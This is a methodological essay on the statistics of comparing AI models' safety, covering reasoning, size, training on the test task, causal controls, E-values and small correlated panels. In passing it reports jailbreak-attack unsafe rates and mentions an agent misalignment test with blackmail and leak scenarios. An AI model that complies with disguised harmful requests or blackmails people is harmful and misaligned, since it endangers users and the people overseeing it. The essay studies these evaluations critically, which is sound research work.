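The ranking also makes it hard to attribute safety to reasoning, because two of the three least safe families, Seed-OSS and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, consist of models that can reason. Seed-OSS-36B came out in August 2025, the same month as GPT-OSS, so neither reasoning nor release date can explain why the two are at opposite ends of the ranking. Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning mode and doesn't use a mixture of experts, is among the five safest. Adjusting for release date alone wouldn't isolate the cause either, because three models from the second half of 2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, which was more than a year old by then.

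Li and colleagues also compared models from the same developer, and these comparisons are less favourable to reasoning. For each of Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alibaba trained an instruct version, which answers directly, and a thinking version from the same base model. The thinking versions were less safe without an additional attack but safer under the strongest attacks. Mistral's Ministral-3-14B also comes in instruct and reasoning versions, and the instruct version was safer throughout. Across the pairs, Li and colleagues describe the reasoning versions as generally more vulnerable to disguised prompts and to the milder additional attacks.

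Ten of the models let the user switch reasoning on or off, so comparing the two settings also keeps the weights the same. Without additional attacks, turning reasoning on was associated with a rise in Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate on the SorryBench test set from 7.0% to 21.9%, but a fall in GLM-4.5-Air's from 14.9% to 12.3%. The average over four such models rose from 9.3% to 16.3%, partly because Li and colleagues also counted unsafe text in the reasoning itself. But under the strongest attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests, with reasoning off and to none with it on.

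The overall ranking uses each model's worst result, which usually comes from the strongest attack, so it gives most weight to the conditions in which reasoning helps most. Ranking models by their unsafe rates without additional attacks might have led to the opposite conclusion about reasoning.

Comparing these models with the switch on and off gives good evidence that reasoning protects many of them against the strongest attacks, because the developer, date and safety training stay the same. No such comparison exists for mixture of experts, so Li and colleagues have some grounds for treating the two properties differently. But the switch only changes whether a model reasons before it answers. A model with the switch off has still had reasoning training, so the comparison can't show how that training affected the model's behaviour in general.

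The distilled models come closer to testing the training itself. DeepSeek made them by further training other developers' models on reasoning written by its own R1 model. After this training, the unsafe rate of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6% under one of the milder attacks. The increase is far too large to be noise, but it shows the effect of DeepSeek's training method on a model that Meta had already trained to refuse. OpenAI's training method for GPT-OSS may well have a different effect. Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the balance of training data and recommend that developers make safety an explicit goal when they distil. If they are right, the reasoning examples could be harmless when combined with enough safety training.

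The evidence therefore supports the claim that reasoning often helps a model resist severe attacks but often makes it less safe on ordinary harmful requests, which is narrower than the claim about the three safest models. Without a measure of OpenAI's and Alibaba's safety work, we can't calculate how much of their lead comes from that work and how much comes from reasoning.

### Conflicting results on model size

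Studies disagree more openly about model size than about reasoning. Nakao and Takemoto found larger open-weight models to be safer, both in the crude correlation and with release date held constant. In *Strata-Sword*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models and reported a "clear scaling law" within model series, with larger models safer. Li and colleagues found no general correlation between size and safety. Larger models were safer within the Gemma family but less safe within the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 distilled families.

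Zhao and colleagues' figures are less uniform than their summary. They sorted harmful requests into three levels by how much reasoning a model needs to recognise the harm. These are the unsafe rates in English for the smallest and largest models in each series, or, for DeepSeek, the 7B and 14B models.

| Series | Plain requests | Simple disguise | Complex disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7B → 13B | 50.0% → 10.0% | 49.5% → 46.3% | 73.5% → 71.5% |
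| DeepSeek-R1, 7B → 14B | 38.4% → 10.0% | 38.0% → 22.0% | 69.7% → 69.9% |
| Mistral, 7B → Large | 46.0% → 30.0% | 54.0% → 26.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 3.0% → 4.0% | 3.0% → 5.0% | 35.0% → 41.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B → 32B | 2.0% → 2.0% | 18.4% → 21.0% | 74.4% → 67.8% |

Llama, which Zhao and colleagues give as an example of the scaling law, was slightly less safe at 70 billion weights than at 8 billion. With only 400 English prompts, the difference could be chance, but it isn't an improvement. Qwen3's average over the three levels fell from 31.6% at 8 billion weights to 27.7% at 14 billion, then rose to 30.3% at 32 billion.

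In Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1, the larger model's advantage is mostly on plain requests. It almost disappears under complex disguise, where Mistral's larger model has no real advantage either. Llama and Qwen3 already refused nearly all plain requests at their smallest size, so their larger models had little room to improve. This pattern could explain much of the disagreement between the two larger studies. Nakao and Takemoto gave direct instructions, without attacks and with reasoning switched off wherever possible, and many of their models complied most of the time. Li and colleagues ranked models by their worst result under attack. A larger model may be better both at recognising a plainly harmful instruction and at following a disguised one.

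Li and colleagues could test this explanation with the results they already have. Three of their five test sets contain no disguised prompts, and they ran every model on these sets without additional attacks. If size lowers the unsafe rate in those results but not in the worst-case ones, the choice of test explains the conflict. If it doesn't, the conflict must come from the models or the analysis.

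The panels differ in ways that could affect their results. Nakao and Takemoto's smallest model has 0.6 billion weights, while Li and colleagues' has 3 billion. If safety improves with size mainly among very small models, only Nakao and Takemoto's panel would show it. Li and colleagues also included many reasoning models, and the model families in their panel contain few models each. Their finding about GPT-OSS is based on two models.

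The analyses also differ. Nakao and Takemoto's regression estimated no difference between family baselines, so its slope for size combines comparisons between and within families. Li and colleagues' family trends use only comparisons within families. The two approaches can give opposite trends, as in the reasoning example. Suppose a careless developer's models with 3 and 8 billion weights have unsafe rates of 50% and 55%, and a careful developer's models with 30 and 70 billion have rates of 10% and 15%. Each developer's larger model is 5 percentage points worse, but the rank correlation between size and unsafe rate across all four models is −0.6. The difference in analysis can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also found no overall correlation with size across all families.

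Models in the same family may differ in more than size. Zhao and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1-14B as a safer, larger version of DeepSeek-R1-7B, but DeepSeek built the 7B model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, and the 14B model on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B. A later 8B model, built on Qwen3-8B, had an average unsafe rate of 16% in English, compared with 34% for the 14B model. The largest distilled model started from Meta's Llama. Zhao and colleagues find that this family gets safer with size, and Li and colleagues find that it gets less safe, but neither result isolates the effect of size because the starting model changes too.

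The choice of test is the best supported of these explanations, because the size advantage shrinks as the test gets harder, even when the same two models take every part of it. But this evidence comes from a few pairs of models, and two of the three pairs with a clear size advantage, the DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral pairs, differ in more than size.

### Training on the test task

Researchers who use capability in place of size face another confounder, because a benchmark score depends on both what a model knows and how much practice it has had with that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) separated the two experimentally in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They posted the first version in July 2024, and the models are now several generations old, but the problem remains.

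Training on the test task doesn't mean showing a model the test questions in advance, which would be cheating. A developer might include question-and-answer dialogues in the pretraining text, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark results. From late 2023, technical reports began to mention such practices. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore divided 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023 and fitted this equation:

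accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c₀) + θN + r + error

C is the compute used in pretraining, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c₀ is the point on the logarithmic compute scale at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

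The researchers could not calculate an adjustment for earlier training on similar questions, because developers rarely publish their training data. Instead, they gave every model the same additional training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. The additional training raised the older models' scores a great deal but the newer models' scores only a little, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar training.

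To check this interpretation, they created the confounding on purpose by giving the additional training only to copies of older models. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. After both groups received a further round of training, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Training on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach mathematics as well as test technique, in which case the adjustment removes real differences in ability. On MMLU, however, the newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing more. When the researchers stopped listing the options and instead scored answers by how probable a model rated each one as a continuation of the question, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 to 0.8 points with no additional training. On ARC, a set of school science questions, newer models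 had no lead until the researchers rewrote it as multiple choice, and then they led by 12 points. The case is weaker for GSM8K, where no such change of format separates skill from practice.

The adjustment also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 was ahead of Llama 2, and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three improved with compute in much the same way.

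Adding dialogues and instructions to the pretraining text may raise a model's scores on capability benchmarks and also change how readily it follows a harmful instruction. The added text would then be a common cause of the capability score and the unsafe rate. The two could be strongly correlated even if a model's underlying knowledge had no influence on its safety.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the same approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Different benchmarks often rank the same models differently, but after the models received identical training for each benchmark, the rankings within a family agreed almost perfectly, even where they had strongly disagreed before. Zhang and colleagues also report that a single factor then accounted for almost all of the variation in scores. A capability composite built from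 these scores would be easier to interpret than one built from raw scores, but it would measure what a model can achieve after such training, which may differ from what it does when a user first uses it.

Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the method depends on the choice of training data. When they trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model then practises on the benchmark questions and is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Models that other researchers had trained for reasoning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had published scores averaging 27 points higher than the base model's. After Wang and Heckel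 gave all the models this practice, the lead almost vanished. Only a few models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent advantage.

Wang and Heckel conclude that much of what looks like better reasoning is familiarity with the task. But the practice they gave base models was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is also how several of the compared models had learned to reason. A base model that has had this practice can no longer clearly represent models without reasoning training. The gap may have closed partly because the practice gave the base model some of the property under study.

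Giving every model the same training also requires access to the weights, which rules out most proprietary models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) follows OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, so the developer stays the same. Capability rose over that period, but OpenAI's post-training also changed, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of the two. It describes the problem as "intrinsic to the domain", because outsiders can't rerun a company's post-training with one part changed.

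## Which variables to adjust for, and how much hidden confounding a result survives

Comparing only models by the same developer removes the developer as a confounder. But including every recorded property in a regression can make the estimate worse, because adjusting for some variables removes part of the effect under study and adjusting for others introduces new bias.

### Total and direct effects

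Suppose that larger models are more capable and that capability changes how a model responds to a harmful instruction. Capability is then a mediator, a variable through which size affects behaviour. If the effects are linear, two equations describe them:

capability = a × size + other causes

unsafe rate = d × size + b × capability + other causes

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the total effect of size, d + ab. The direct effect, d, is how much the rate would change if size changed while capability stayed the same.

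In an invented example, a tenfold increase in size raises a capability score by 20 points, and each of those points lowers the unsafe rate by half a percentage point. At equal capability, the tenfold increase raises the unsafe rate by 4 percentage points. A regression on size alone would give the total effect of size, 4 − 10 = −6 percentage points, while one that also includes capability would give +4.

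Both numbers are correct. A developer about to train a model ten times as large by the same recipe needs the total effect, because the larger model will also be more capable. A developer compressing a large model to a tenth of its size while keeping its benchmark scores needs the direct effect, and should expect the unsafe rate to fall by 4 points. A paper that reports +4 as "the effect of size" would mislead the first developer.

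Adding capability to the regression gives the direct effect of size only if nothing else affects both capability and behaviour. Long post-training probably affects both. In the next example, size and post-training each raise capability by one level, post-training lowers the unsafe rate by 10 points, and size has no effect on the rate.

| | Short post-training | Long post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | capability 1, 50% unsafe | capability 2, 40% unsafe |
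| Large model | capability 2, 50% unsafe | capability 3, 40% unsafe |

At capability level 2, the large model is 10 points less safe than the small one. The small model could only have reached that level through long post-training, which also made it safer. A researcher who adjusts for capability without recording post-training will wrongly attribute this difference to size.

Medical researchers often can't tell a mediator from a confounder because they measured everything at once. In an example from *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues, 2025), obesity may reduce how much people exercise, and exercise may reduce obesity, so researchers are sometimes advised to report results with and without adjustment for obesity. The order of events is clearer for AI models. A developer fixes a model's size before training begins, so capability can't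 be a common cause of size and behaviour. For reasoning training, whether capability is a confounder or a mediator depends on when it was measured. The base model's score may be a confounder, if developers choose their strongest base models for this training. Panels usually contain only the finished model's score, which is partly a result of the training.

### Selection by release

In the table above, capability is a collider, a variable that two others affect. Holding a collider fixed can make its causes correlate even if they are independent. Choosing which models to study can have the same effect.

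Suppose developers have 100 candidate models, of which 25 are capable and safe, 25 are capable but unsafe, 25 are safe but not capable, and 25 are neither. They release all but the last group.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Safe among candidates | Safe among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Not capable | 25 | 25, all withheld | 50% | 100% |

Capability and safety are unrelated among the candidates. Among the 75 released models, half of the capable ones and all of the others are safe, so capability and safety have a correlation of −0.5. Even error-free tests of every released model would therefore show that capability goes with unsafe behaviour. *Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data* (Furia, Torkar and Feldt, 2023) describes the same pattern among successful actors. If either talent or good looks can bring success, the more talented of them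 will tend to be worse looking, although the two traits are presumably independent in the population.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the release rule. Selection creates a negative correlation when strength in one trait makes up for weakness in the other. If developers also released five of the 25 models that are neither capable nor safe, 83% of the less capable released models would be safe instead of 100%. If they withheld only the capable but unsafe models, perhaps as too dangerous, all the capable released models would be safe but only half of the less capable ones, so capability would seem to improve safety. There would be no bias if capability multiplied the chance of release by the same factor for safe and unsafe models. For example, if developers released 80% of capable safe models, 40% of capable unsafe ones, 40% of less capable safe ones and 20% of less capable unsafe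 ones, two thirds of the released models would be safe in both capability groups.

Leaderboards add further selection. People choose which models to submit, and a researcher may then study only the top 50 by average score. A model with a poor score on one benchmark can still reach the top 50 if it does well on the others. Scores on different benchmarks will therefore correlate less positively among these models than among all submissions, and perhaps negatively.

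A validity filter, which drops models whose answers a scoring program can't read, can have the opposite effect. Weak models often get the required format wrong, and cautious models may refuse in ordinary prose that the program can't parse. The weak models that pass are therefore likely to be those that rarely refuse, which would make weak models look less safe than they are. Wang and colleagues' study of AI agents lost four of its 22 models, partly because of such a filter. Four models are too few to reverse a strong correlation in most panels, but they could affect a weak one.

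A customer can still use such a correlation to choose among released models, but a developer would gain nothing by making a model less capable.

### Why the best prediction can give the wrong answer

Researchers often choose controls by adding variables until a regression's predictions stop improving. Furia and colleagues tested this practice on data from Google's Code Jam, a programming contest. They asked whether a participant's choice of language affects their final rank, using 1,896 results from 105 experienced participants who wrote in C++, Java or Python.

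They fitted four regressions. The first used only the programming language, and the others added, one at a time, the participant, the round of the contest and the total length of the participant's programs. The regression with all four variables predicted best, scoring 14.6 standard errors above the next best. In that regression, Python was associated with better ranks and Java with worse ones, while C++ had no consistent association. Without program length, C++ was associated with better ranks and Python with worse ones, while Java had no consistent association.

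Furia and colleagues trust the regression that leaves out program length. Under the contest rules, length can't affect rank, but both the language and the participant's skill affect length. Length is therefore a collider, and holding it fixed creates a link between language and skill. They suggest that skilled programmers write more concisely, so that a skilled user of a wordy language writes programs as long as those of a weaker user of a concise one.

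Python, a concise language, looked better once length was fixed, whereas that account predicts a gain for the wordier languages. The likelier reason is that "length" is the total over all the problems a participant attempted in a round. Longer totals went with better ranks, presumably because they came from people who had solved more problems. Someone who reaches the same total in Python as a rival does in Java has probably solved more of them. Length is still a collider on this account, but it is also nearly a measure of the outcome, which explains why it predicts so well.

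The study is weak evidence about programming languages, because the associations are clear only with 50% probability intervals and the 95% intervals include zero. It is still good evidence that choosing controls by predictive accuracy can lead to adjusting for a variable that should be left out when estimating a causal effect. A similar mistake is possible in a study of how reasoning training affects violation rates. Adjusting for the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests would probably improve the prediction, because refusal training affects both rates, but it would hide any effect that reasoning training has by making a model refuse more of everything.

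Inoue and colleagues show a milder failure, in which automatic selection drops variables it should have kept. They estimated how much low income in 1971 raised the risk of death by 1992 in 1,461 American adults. When they adjusted for the five variables their causal graph required, the estimated increase was 4.4 percentage points. A procedure that kept only the variables that predicted death dropped race and education, which are on back-door paths in the graph, and the estimate rose to 6.9 points. The confidence intervals overlap and the graph is an assumption, so the example shows that the choice of controls can change an estimate but is weaker evidence about which estimate is right.

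When nobody knows the full causal graph, Inoue and colleagues recommend adjusting for every variable that precedes the property and affects the property, the outcome or both. They also recommend adjusting for stand-ins for unmeasured common causes, which is a reason to include the developer when nobody has recorded safety-training effort. But they would leave out any variable that affects the outcome only through the property. Suppose a chip shortage stopped some developers from doing reasoning training but did not otherwise affect their models' behaviour. Adjusting for the shortage would mean comparing only models that it affected equally, which would discard differences in that training that arose by chance. Hidden confounders would then account for a larger share of the remaining differences, so the bias would grow.

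The right controls also depend on which effect is being estimated. Elazar and colleagues drew one causal graph for their study of training text. They had to adjust for three variables to estimate whether models memorise whole sentences, but only one to estimate whether models rely on how often two names appear together.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Even a well-chosen set of controls omits unmeasured variables. Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) reports that 52 of 69 medical papers sampled as a comparison group didn't discuss unmeasured confounding.

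The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced, answers the question for a ratio of two rates. Suppose that a hidden trait multiplies a model's unsafe rate by g, and that it is g times as common in the less safe group as in the safer one. The trait distorts the comparison most when every model in the less safe group has it. If models without the trait have the rate r, the less safe group then averages gr. In the safer group, a share 1/g of the models has the trait, and the average is r(2 − 1/g). The ratio of the two averages is g²/(2g − 1). Setting this equal to the observed ratio RR and solving for g gives

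E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

In the hospital study, the median violation rate was 72.8% for open-weight models and 23.7% for proprietary ones. The ratio of these rates is 3.07, which gives an E-value of about 5.6. This E-value is only illustrative, because the formula's derivation uses averages rather than medians.

Safety training could be a confounder of this strength. Suppose models with light safety training have a violation rate of 72.8%, and models with thorough safety training have a rate of 13.0%, which is 5.6 times lower. Suppose also that all the open-weight models had light training, as did 18% of the proprietary ones, or about five of 26. The open-weight models would then average 72.8% and the proprietary models 23.7%, even though publishing the weights made no difference to behaviour.

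An effect of that size is quite possible. Among the proprietary models, GPT-3.5 Turbo's violation rate is about seven times the Claude average, though these models also differ in age and capability. The imbalance is harder to believe, because it requires every open-weight developer to have neglected safety training. If such neglect were only four times as common among open-weight models, it would have to multiply the violation rate by about 10 to explain the whole gap. If it were less than 3.07 times as common, no effect on the violation rate could be large enough. Safety-training effort could therefore explain most of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if almost every open-weight developer made little effort.

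Effort might also be a mediator. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights may spend less on safety training because users can train it away. The difference in effort would then be part of the total effect of the decision to publish, so a researcher estimating that effect shouldn't adjust for effort.

An E-value of 5.6 would be high in epidemiology, where relatively few causes multiply the risk of a disease that much. In Inoue and colleagues' study of income and death, the risk ratio was 1.27 and the E-value 1.86. But AI models differ far more from one another, with the highest violation rate in the hospital study more than 15 times the lowest, so a hidden confounder with a risk ratio of 5.6 would be unremarkable. The E-value also depends on how a researcher counts the outcome. The same medians give an E-value of 5.1 when expressed as shares without a violation (27.2% and 76.3%).

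### Bounds based on explained variance

Most studies of model panels report correlations or regression slopes, so a ratio of rates is an awkward measure of a confounder's strength. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, use partial R² instead. This is the share of variation the confounder would explain out of what the other variables leave unexplained. A confounder has two such values, one for the property and one for the outcome. The method doesn't assume how the confounder is distributed, and it also covers several confounders acting together.

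A hidden confounder can reduce an estimated slope to zero when

R²(outcome) × R²(property) / (1 − R²(property)) = t² / df,

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the regression's residual degrees of freedom. Setting the two R² values equal and solving gives the robustness value. In the income study it was 7.6%, so a confounder that explained 7.6% of the remaining variation in both income and death could account for the whole association.

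Nakao and Takemoto didn't report robustness values, but their published figures are enough to estimate them. The confidence intervals from their regression imply t values of about 4.2 for size and 5.7 for release date. With 42 degrees of freedom, these give robustness values of about 47% and 57%. A hidden confounder would have to account for nearly half of the remaining variation in both size and violation rate to explain away the association with size. Just under 30% of each would be enough for the confidence interval to reach zero, and even that figure is too high because the calculation treats related models as independent.

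Release date has a higher robustness value than size, but its effect is more doubtful. Developers have changed their safety training over time, so safety effort could easily share half of its variation with release date. Effort is less likely to track size that closely, because developers often release several sizes at once with similar post-training. The exception would be if they put much more effort into their largest models. The robustness value measures how strong a confounder must be to explain away an effect, but judging whether such a confounder is likely requires knowing how developers work.

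Researchers can partly replace such judgement by comparing the hidden confounder with a variable they measured. Inoue and colleagues found that their income result would survive a confounder three times as strong as sex. According to *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023), a result is considerably more credible if such a comparison rules out confounders strong enough to overturn it. In the hospital study, release date explains about 43% of the variation in violation rate that size does not explain. A hidden variable as closely related to the rate as release date would still have to explain about half of the remaining variation in size to overturn the result.

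Comparing a hidden confounder with the recorded variables is less reassuring for AI models than for people. Epidemiologists usually record the causes they expect to matter most, such as age and smoking, but researchers studying AI models record what is easy to look up. The training choices that probably matter most are often company secrets, so a hidden confounder may easily be stronger than a recorded variable such as release date.

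### Learning the causal graph from a leaderboard

All these methods need a researcher to supply the causal graph, or at least to know which variables come first. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the graph from data in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lists 4,576 models with scores on six benchmarks, and traced 3,360 of them to the base models they were fine-tuned from. A base model is a common cause of all its descendants' capabilities, so Jin and colleagues analysed the descendants of each base model separately.

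The method assumes that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities, with the same weights for every base model. It also assumes that the capabilities affect one another linearly and without loops, and that the same capabilities affect the same others in every base model, although the strengths of these effects may differ. Finally, it assumes that each capability has its own source of variation, which is independent of the others and not normally distributed. The sources can't be normal because many different mixtures of independent normal variables produce identical data. The method finds the independent sources for each base model, then searches for a single ordering of the capabilities that fits all the base models.

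The best fit was a chain in which general problem-solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects advanced mathematics. The result covers descendants of only four base models from 2024: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Jin and colleagues started with the eight most common base models and kept the five whose scores varied in similar ways. They then dropped Qwen2-7B because the other four fitted the assumptions better, so the good fit is partly a result of how they chose the data.

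According to the study's blog post (2025), adding two smaller base models changed the chain. The first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, so the link between the first two capabilities depends on the choice of base models. The link to mathematics was more stable.

Jin and colleagues also tested that link experimentally by fine-tuning models on data from IFEval, the leaderboard's test of instruction following, and measuring whether mathematics improved. The last column gives the average for the instruction-tuned versions on the leaderboard, excluding those specialised in mathematics.

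| Base model | IFEval, before → after | Mathematics, before → after | Mathematics, leaderboard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12% → 50% | 5% → 5% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% → 50% | 23% → 28% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% → 55% | 29% → 32% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% → 63% | 13% → 12% | 17% |

Mathematics scores rose a little in the two Qwen models but not in the other two. Jin and colleagues count this as support for their graph, which also has a stronger link for Qwen than for Llama. But training Qwen2.5-14B on instructions alone added 3 points, while the leaderboard versions score 26 points above the base model. Some of the other 23 points may come from better instruction following than this small experiment produced. A simpler explanation is that teams often include mathematics in the data they use to fine-tune models to follow instructions.

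That choice of data would be a common cause of both capabilities, and it is made after pretraining, so analysing each base model separately doesn't remove it. The method rules it out only by assuming that the sources of variation are independent. The same problem would arise for unsafe behaviour, which none of the six benchmarks measures. A researcher could add a safety score for each model, but would then have to assume that fine-tuners' efforts on safety and capability vary independently, even though the same team usually decides both.

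## Few models, and models that are related

Even with the right controls, a panel may have too few models to distinguish a real association from chance. Many of the models also share a developer or a base model, so a panel can provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

### More prompts don't add models

A correlation across models is partly due to chance in which prompts the researchers used to measure each model's rate and which models they tested. Adding prompts reduces only the error from the choice of prompts.

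In the hospital study, each model received 270 harmful instructions. If a model's true violation rate is p, its measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/270), which is at most 3.0 percentage points. The rates of the 72 models have a standard deviation of 27.8 points, so this error accounts for about 1% of the variance between them. If each model had received unlimited instructions of the same kind, the correlation between release date and violation rate would change from −0.61 to about −0.62.

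Wang and colleagues made the same comparison for five of the tests in their study of AI agents. The largest standard error for any model was only 13% to 25% of the standard deviation between models, depending on the test. But even a precise score can depend on the kind of scenario. On their misalignment test, for example, models' scores on the blackmail and leak scenarios agreed only moderately, so new kinds of scenario could change the ranking. Testing with more prompts also can't show how a model would have behaved if its developer had trained it with a different random seed.

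*OmniVCBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about cell biology, has 6,077 questions, but only eleven models took both its multiple-choice and open-answer versions. Their scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation was about 0.96 among the seven open-weight models and 0.21 among the four proprietary ones. Four models are too few to show whether proprietary models really differ, however many questions they answer.

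### How many models a correlation needs

The usual interval for a correlation comes from a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts the correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent models. The 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), converted back to the scale of r. For a correlation of 0.5 among 18 models, z is 0.55 and the interval for r runs from 0.04 to 0.78. The formula is slightly too optimistic for rank correlations.

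The same transformation gives the number of models needed for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the correlation is real:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + 3

Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 independent models, while 0.5 requires 29 and 0.62 requires 18. Wang and colleagues likewise calculated that 0.62 is the smallest correlation detectable with 18 models at this statistical power.

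A non-significant result from a small panel is weak evidence that two measures are unrelated. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a non-significant correlation of −0.23 between safety on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, and success at ordinary customer-service tasks. When they resampled the developers, the interval ran from −0.79 to +0.23, so safer models could have a strong tendency to do worse on the customer-service tasks or a weak tendency to do better.

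### A trade-off that came and went

Wang and colleagues also report an early finding that disappeared when they tested more models. R-Judge, one of their four benchmarks, tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of an agent's actions. Its specificity is the share of harmless records that the model judges to be harmless. Among the first seven models, specificity correlated at −0.64 with AgentHarm safety. Models that did less of the harmful tasks also tended to raise more false alarms, which looked like a trade-off between safety and good judgement. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

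The larger panel did not disprove the trade-off. The Fisher interval for the first estimate, from seven models, runs from −0.94 to +0.22. This includes zero, so the first estimate had not established a trade-off. The interval for the second, from 18 models, runs from −0.45 to +0.48, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven models from the 18. In a quarter of these sets, the correlation was at least 0.5 in absolute value, about what chance would produce for seven unrelated models and two unrelated scores. A correlation as strong as −0.64 would occur by chance about one time in seven. Researchers who compare several pairs of benchmarks across so few models should expect to find a strong correlation in at least one pair by chance.

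The near-zero correlation isn't stable either. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. Their published scores show that the lowest value comes from leaving out OpenAI's six models and the highest from leaving out Meta's three Llama models, so the result for models in general depends on whether the panel includes Meta's.

Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety on the misalignment test also changed when they added models in two stages.

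| Models | Number | Correlation between capability and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

Rescaling the capability scores for the larger panel changed the original value to −0.45. The correlation looks weaker in the full panel, but the interval for the change (+0.27) runs from −0.25 to +0.78. The original interval, from −0.85 to +0.09, already included zero. The data are compatible with a real decline, with no change, and with no correlation in the first place.

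Before the second stage, Wang and colleagues predicted that the correlation across all models would lie between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate fell within the predicted range, but its interval included −0.44. The test was also weak, because the full panel includes the 21 models that prompted the question and the six that had already weakened the correlation. Only the last 13 models are new evidence, and their Fisher interval runs from about −0.54 to +0.56.

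The mix of developers alone doesn't explain the weaker correlation. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel, keeping the original mix of developers, the median correlation was −0.17. Newer models may differ from older ones, but the study can't establish that.

Comparing models from the same developer doesn't settle the question. The correlation was +0.71 among five Anthropic models, +0.59 among eight from OpenAI, −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect correlation in one direction or the other occurs by chance one time in 12. These figures may reflect real differences between developers or just noise.

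### What related models are worth

The Fisher interval assumes that every model is independent evidence. Models in the same family share training data, methods and sometimes weights, so a tenth Llama model usually adds less information than the first model from a new developer.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. *How large are the consequences of covariate imbalance in cluster randomized trials* defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

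ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

It is 0 if models in a family are no more alike than models from different families, and 1 if they are identical. With m models in each family, the variance of an average across the panel is larger than it would be for independent models by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the number of models divided by the design effect. Nakao and Takemoto fitted their regression to 45 open-weight models in four families, an average of 11.25 per family. If the ICC were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 10.25 × 0.5 = 6.1, and the 45 models would give an effective sample size of about seven. Adding more models from the same four families could not raise it above eight, which is the number of families divided by the ICC.

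The value of 0.5 is an assumption. The averages and standard deviations that Nakao and Takemoto report for Llama, Qwen and Gemma suggest an ICC of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for the violation rate, which would leave between 15 and 22 effective models. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only three families. Their test of differences between families, which covers all 72 models including the proprietary ones, implies that family accounts for about 58% of the variance in the models' ranks.

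The full loss applies only to a property that all members of a family share, such as an architecture or a developer's refusal policy. If the property also varies within families, as size does, the design effect for a simple regression slope is approximately

1 + (m − 1) × (ICC of the outcome) × (ICC of the property).

If every family had the same range of sizes, the second ICC would be about zero and the estimated effect of size would lose almost no precision. Release date falls between size and developers' policies, because some families began and ended earlier than others. The same 45 models can therefore be a reasonable sample for studying size but a very small one for studying developers' policies.

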